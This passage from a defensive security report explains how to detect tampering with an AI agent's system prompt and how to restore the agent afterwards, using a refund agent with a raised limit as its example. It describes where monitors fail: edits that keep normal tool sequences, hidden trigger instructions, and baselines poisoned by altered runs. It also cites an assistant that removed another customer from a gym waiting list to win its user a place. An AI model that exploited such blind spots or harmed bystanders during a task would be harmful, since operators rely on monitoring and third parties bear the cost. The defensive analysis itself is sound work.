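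Unlike the trace studies, this is direct evidence that scheduled questions can reveal a changed system prompt. But the models answered questions without using tools, and each altered prompt gave the model a general outlook that could affect many answers. An edit that matters only when a consultant asks about one company would probably not change the answers to five general questions.

Frequent testing also causes more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, the shop should expect about 18 a year from one daily test, and a company with 50 agents should expect two or three a day. A threshold of 0.001 would reduce this to one every few years for a single agent, but the test would need more answers to detect the same change.

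### Recognising an agent from ordinary conversation

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a classifier to tell whether two conversations come from the same model and system prompt. They trained it on conversations between a "detective" model and other agents, then tested it on five prompts that were not in the training data. Guessing would score 0.5, and the classifier scored 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50.

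At one setting with 50 conversations, the classifier recognised 76.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 7.3% of the pairs with different prompts. An operator who used that setting to watch for changes would miss about 7% of changed prompts and get a false alarm in about 24% of checks on an unchanged agent. With a single conversation, the classifier recognised only 36.7% of matching pairs. The operator could choose a setting that gives fewer false alarms, but it would miss more changes.

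Smaller edits are also harder to detect. In a related test, White and colleagues distinguished a prompt from its short summary with nearly 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell below 80% when the two prompts were paraphrases of each other. The refund agent's altered prompt might differ from the approved one by a single digit, and most conversations would not reveal the change.

White and colleagues also tried the classifier on the public chat assistants of five airlines. With 50 conversations from each, it scored 0.927 even after they removed airline names and disguised the flight details. The classifier can therefore tell one airline's assistant from another's. Detecting an edit to a single assistant would probably be harder, since most of its prompt would stay the same.

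### Tests of the model and tests of the agent

Other researchers monitor the language-model services that agents use. *You've Changed* (2025) compares simple features of a model's text, such as word count and the share of long words, at different times. The method can also detect subtle prompt injection. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services return with each token (a word or part of a word). A request with one token of input and one of output is enough to detect a change as small as one step of further training.

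*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims to make frequent checks cheap, and it includes a changed system prompt among the changes a service may undergo. But if the shop sent such a test straight to its model provider, the request would bypass n8n and the system prompt stored there. The test could reveal a changed model but would miss the changed refund limit. To test the agent, the shop has to send test emails to the mailbox that customers use.

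### A baseline recorded too late

If someone raises the refund limit in March and the shop starts recording normal runs in April, the detector learns that large refunds are normal. It would then be more likely to flag the agent after the shop restored the right limit. TraceAegis is especially vulnerable because it never discards a tool ordering it has learned. A few altered runs in the logs could lead it to accept their tool sequence until someone rebuilds the rules from clean data.

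Regular retraining creates the same risk later. Sequeira and colleagues suggest updating their system with newly observed runs, which reduces false alarms when customers ask for new things. But an update after an undetected change would train the system to treat the altered behaviour as normal.

The shop can reduce this risk by storing the configuration's hash with every trace and learning only from runs whose hash matches the approved version. An intruder who controls the server can fake a match, so the shop should also keep its original baseline on another machine and compare every new baseline with it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current frameworks for running agents don't keep such baselines from one session to the next, so the shop would have to build the storage itself. The refund tests don't need a baseline because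 their expected results come from the written returns policy.

### Updates that look like tampering

A model provider can change an agent's behaviour by updating the model, even if no one has altered the platform. When the provider doesn't announce the update, the shift in the agent's answers can look like an attack. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether providers' public documents let outsiders determine when a model has changed.

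Harmless edits can also change an agent's behaviour. Kröger and Barkett warn that even a typing error in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied 288,000 responses to find out whether outputs reveal a copied prompt. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut their method's score on a set of short, structured answers from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing. An operator monitoring an agent with such a method could therefore mistake a change in tone for a new prompt.

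An alert on the configuration or an approved change request may explain the shift. If neither does, the operator can run the same tests on a second copy of the agent, built from the approved configuration on a separate installation that uses the same model service. If both copies show the same shift, the model provider is the likely cause. If only the live agent does, someone should examine its platform. The second copy adds to the cost, but the operator can leave it switched off until a test fails.

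Changes in the business also cause alerts. After a product recall, the refund agent might handle ten times as many complaints, with larger amounts and unfamiliar wording. False alerts would then cluster, and the shop could get more than 7 in a day without any tampering. Staff should know about the recall before they judge the count, but they shouldn't ignore the alerts altogether, because fraudulent refunds are also harder to notice in a busy week.

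### Misuse within the usual tool calls

If an attacker raises the refund agent's limit, the agent still looks up the order, requests the refund and sends an email. A detector that learns only the order of calls cannot detect the change. One that examines the content of the calls might flag an unusually large amount, but Zavrak's results suggest that such changes are hard to detect. In one test, a detector caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both a tool's inputs and its replies, but only 36.8% of those that altered the inputs alone. Replacing one value with another often looked like normal variation.

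TraceAegis had a similar weakness with the purchasing agent. Using DeepSeek-V3, it caught all 150 runs with unfamiliar sequences but missed 20 of the 150 with a familiar order but wrong content.

When the rule is known, a simple check works better than a learned detector. A program outside n8n can flag every refund above a €100 limit, as long as it receives accurate payment records. The payment provider's records are the safest source.

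Some changes stay hidden until a particular request arrives. The survey of agent security describes triggers in a model's weights that cause no unusual behaviour until something activates them. A sentence in a system prompt can work the same way. If the refund agent had instructions to approve any request from one customer, its test results and alert counts would stay normal until that customer wrote.

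An assistant that only writes answers may make no suspicious tool calls. Sequeira and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the agent's text, such as a false summary of an email, because their system acts only on tool calls. For an assistant like McKinsey's Lilli, the operator would have to check a sample of answers against the source documents. If one answer in 10,000 were altered, a reviewer who checked 100 random answers a day would take about 100 days on average to reach the first altered one.

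## Restoring an agent after tampering

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper notices a €640 refund that nobody approved. The shop doesn't yet check the refund agent's configuration before each run. Its logs show that someone changed the limit to €900 in the draft at 02:14 on a Monday and published it at 02:20 on Thursday. Staff stop the agent early the following Wednesday, about six days after the change went live.

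Typing €100 back into the prompt would overwrite the evidence and leave the intruder's access in place. A safer repair has six steps.

| Step | Reason for its place in the order |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent or cut off its tools | Every further run can do more harm |
| Copy the configuration and logs | Restoring the agent overwrites the altered text |
| Find out when the change went live | The date shows which backups are safe and which runs need review |
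| Close the way in and restore the approved version | An intruder can change a restored agent again if the way in is still open |
| Issue new credentials | An intruder who is still on the server could copy them |
| Review the agent's runs | The altered text now shows what to look for |

The shop should cancel the payment key at once, even though it should issue a new one only after the server is clean. It should also check the largest refunds on the first day, while the payment provider may still be able to stop some of them.

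### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Staff can switch the workflow off in n8n, but an intruder who controls the server can switch it on again. Cancelling the key at the payment provider stops refunds even if the intruder still controls the server. The shop could let the agent answer simple questions without its refund tool, but only after comparing the whole configuration with the approved version, because the intruder may have changed more than the limit.

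The shutdown may last a long time. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It therefore calls for every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. If the refund agent handles 200 emails a day and a person needs five minutes for each, the shop needs more than two full-time employees to replace it during the shutdown.

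Saul (2026), who leads the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends in *Incident response preparation AI systems* that companies decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking their live services, and assess the consequences of doing nothing. *AI-IRS*, from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI), warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. For example, a company with 50 agents on one server may have to stop all of them if it doesn't know which ones the intruder could edit.

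Before changing anything else, staff should copy the altered workflow, its earlier versions, the saved runs and all logs to another machine. Langflow's *Database migrations* warns that a plain copy of Langflow's default SQLite database can be empty, and recommends using SQLite's own backup commands instead. Staff should open the copy to make sure it contains the flows. They also need the secret key, because Langflow can't decrypt the stored credentials without it. Staff should store the key separately from the copy, because anyone who obtains both can read those credentials.

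### Dating the change

n8n's publication record gives the time when the new limit went live. On Amazon Bedrock, the `PrepareAgent` and alias entries in the log do the same. If the log has gaps, the workflow stored with each saved run can fill them. A program should compare every saved run with the approved version instead of stopping at the first match, since an intruder could have raised the limit for one night, restored it and raised it again later.

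If neither the log nor the saved runs are usable, the review has to start from the last time someone confirmed the agent was unaltered. If that was three weeks ago, the shop has 4,200 runs to review instead of 1,200.

### Why a patch leaves the altered prompt in place

A patch replaces the platform's program, but upgrades are designed to preserve data, including the agent's prompt. To upgrade Langflow, for example, the operator stops it, backs up the database, exports any flows worth saving, installs the new version and starts it on the same database. A flow that an intruder altered before the upgrade will still be there afterwards. The export is useful as evidence, but importing it again would bring the altered flow back.

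To repair a tampered Bedrock agent, Elastic recommends restoring the agent, its tools, its connected agents and its alias to known-good versions, then running `PrepareAgent` again. Restoring only the instructions would leave in place any tool the intruder had added. Elastic also recommends reviewing the code behind the tools and limiting the right to edit agents to a few administrators.

If the intruder could run programs on the server, replacing it is safer than repairing it in place, because one overlooked program could undo the repair. Langflow's *Release notes* recommend something similar for ordinary upgrades, where the operator installs the new version separately, imports the flows and tests them there. After an intrusion, the operator should import the approved flows instead of those on the old server, and patch the new server before it goes online. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious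 Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to speed up their break-ins.

### Backups made after the change

*Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), recommends restoring from backups that are recent, tested and protected. After tampering, unlike after a disk failure, the most recent backup is a bad choice because it may contain the altered agent. An ordinary test would not reveal this, because the altered agent starts and runs normally.

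Suppose the shop backs up n8n every midnight and keeps seven copies. Six of them have the €900 limit in the live version. The oldest, made a little over two hours before the change was published, has the correct live version but also contains the intruder's draft. If the shop restored that copy, the builder could correct a spelling mistake a month later, publish the draft and bring back the €900 limit without noticing.

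Cloudaware's *RC.RP-03* reproduces advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to check backups for signs of compromise and file corruption before using them. For an agent, this means comparing both the draft and the live version with the approved configuration, because a virus scan would not detect the tampering. The shop should check every workflow on the server this way, since an intruder who could edit one agent may have edited others.

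### Replacing every credential the platform held

Restoring the prompt does not disable keys the intruder has already copied. A stolen payment key works from any computer until someone cancels it, and many companies never do. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the valid secrets discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for managing such keys.

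Stored credentials should be replaced even if the platform encrypted them. IBM describes a critical flaw, CVE-2026-7874, in how Langflow encrypts them. An attacker who also obtained the server's secret key could decrypt every stored API key, database password and access token. On other platforms too, an intruder who controls the server can usually decrypt the credentials stored there.

The shop has to replace each key at the service that issued it. According to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, deleting one of Langflow's own keys makes it invalid immediately. Langflow only stores the keys for outside services, so deleting its copy of a payment key would stop the agent from using the key but wouldn't stop the thief. Staff should also check each service for keys they don't recognise, since an intruder may have used a stolen key to create another.

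Elastic's narrower credential step covers only the account that made the unauthorised change. That may be enough if the intruder only had permission to edit a Bedrock agent, but it is not enough if the intruder could read every key stored on a server.

Replacing keys can break other systems. If the shop's website uses the same database password as the refund agent, changing it could take the website offline. *Credential Rotation Blast Radius* (McDaniel, 2026) recommends first checking a key's permissions, users, copies and owner, and planning how to undo the change. After a theft, however, the shop can't go back to the old key. It could prepare a second new password and update the website first, accepting a short delay in replacing the database password but none in replacing the payment key.

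The platform's own encryption key needs replacing too. If an operator simply swaps in a new key, Langflow can't read credentials saved under the old one, but that matters little when the operator is entering new credentials anyway. n8n has a feature for changing the key, which version 3.0 turns on automatically. n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* warns that older versions can't read credentials saved in the new format. An operator who goes back to an older version would need a database backup to recover, and would again have to check that the backup predates the tampering.

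### Sorting the 1,200 runs

At 200 runs a day, the altered agent made 1,200 runs in six days. Reading each for ten minutes would take 200 hours. The shop can cut the review time by sorting the runs by the most harmful action the agent took in each. The numbers below are invented.

| What the run did | Runs | Review | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded more than €100 | 40 | A person reads each one | Only if the provider hasn't sent the money; otherwise the shop must ask for it back |
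| Sent an email to an address not on the order | 10 | A person reads each one | No, but the shop can warn the customer whose data it contained |
| Refunded €100 or less | 760 | A program compares the refund with the order and the returns policy; a person reads mismatches | As for larger refunds, though chasing small sums may cost more than it recovers |
| Refused a refund, or only answered a question | 390 | A person reads a sample of 50 | Usually, by reopening the case |

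If the program finds 38 mismatches among the smaller refunds, a person has 88 runs to read at ten minutes each. Adding three minutes for each of the 50 sampled runs brings the review to about 17 hours. The sample is the weak point because even if all 50 are sound, about 20 of the 390 could still be bad.

Staff can use the altered prompt to make the search more precise. If it contained an instruction to approve anything from one customer, they should read all of that customer's cases, whatever their size. If the instruction was to refuse a certain type of claim, they should review those refusals first.

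Whether the shop can undo an action often depends on how quickly it responds and who else the action affected. ASD's ACSC (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place, and couldn't reverse the removal. No one had tampered with the assistant, but the same problem would arise with a redirected booking agent. Gym staff might put the customer back on the list, but not into a class that had already happened.

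The shop should get the list of refunds from the payment provider instead of n8n, because an intruder who controlled the server could have deleted runs. A refund with no matching run suggests either a deleted run or someone using the stolen key directly. The 1,200 runs are therefore the minimum to review. Refunds made with the key could also have begun before Thursday, since the intruder had access to the workflow by Monday.

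### What official guidance leaves out

The closest official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, CISA and four partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies advise organisations to prepare and test procedures "to detect, contain and recover from agent compromise", and to be able to return an agent to known-good behaviour. They also recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. If the shop did this in advance, it would already have an order for sorting through the agent's actions when something went wrong.

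The agencies' guidance on repairing a changed configuration has no steps for working out when an edit was made, checking whether a backup already contains it, or deciding which credentials to replace. One of their examples shows why the review is hard. An attacker misuses a purchasing agent's permissions, and the logs look legitimate because the actions appear under the agent's trusted identity.

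NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. Its ten practices include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before a restart. But they concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. A refund agent that follows an intruder's prompt is obeying an attacker, so its refunds fall outside this definition. The agencies' ordinary definition of a cybersecurity incident would cover the break-in, but it doesn't help with an altered prompt.

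### Signs that the agent is safe to restart

SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a readiness questionnaire whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. Most signs of recovery support only the second, weaker claim.

| Sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| The configuration matches the approved version | Someone may have approved the version after the tampering, or a compromised server may report one text and run another |
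| The server runs the patched version | The intruder may have added an account or a program before the patch |
| The old payment key no longer works | The intruder may have created another key, or may still hold the mailbox password |
| All the test emails produce the right result | The altered prompt may affect only requests that the tests don't include |
| The number of alerts is back to normal | The detector may have learned from the altered runs |
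| The audit log shows no new edits | Logging may be off, or the intruder may be writing directly to the database |

The shop can reduce the risk by restarting the agent gradually, much as ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend for new agents. For the first week, a colleague could approve every refund. At a minute each, about 130 refunds would take a little over two hours a day. If the shop never finds out how the intruder got in, it should keep requiring approval for larger refunds after that week, because the intruder could return the same way.
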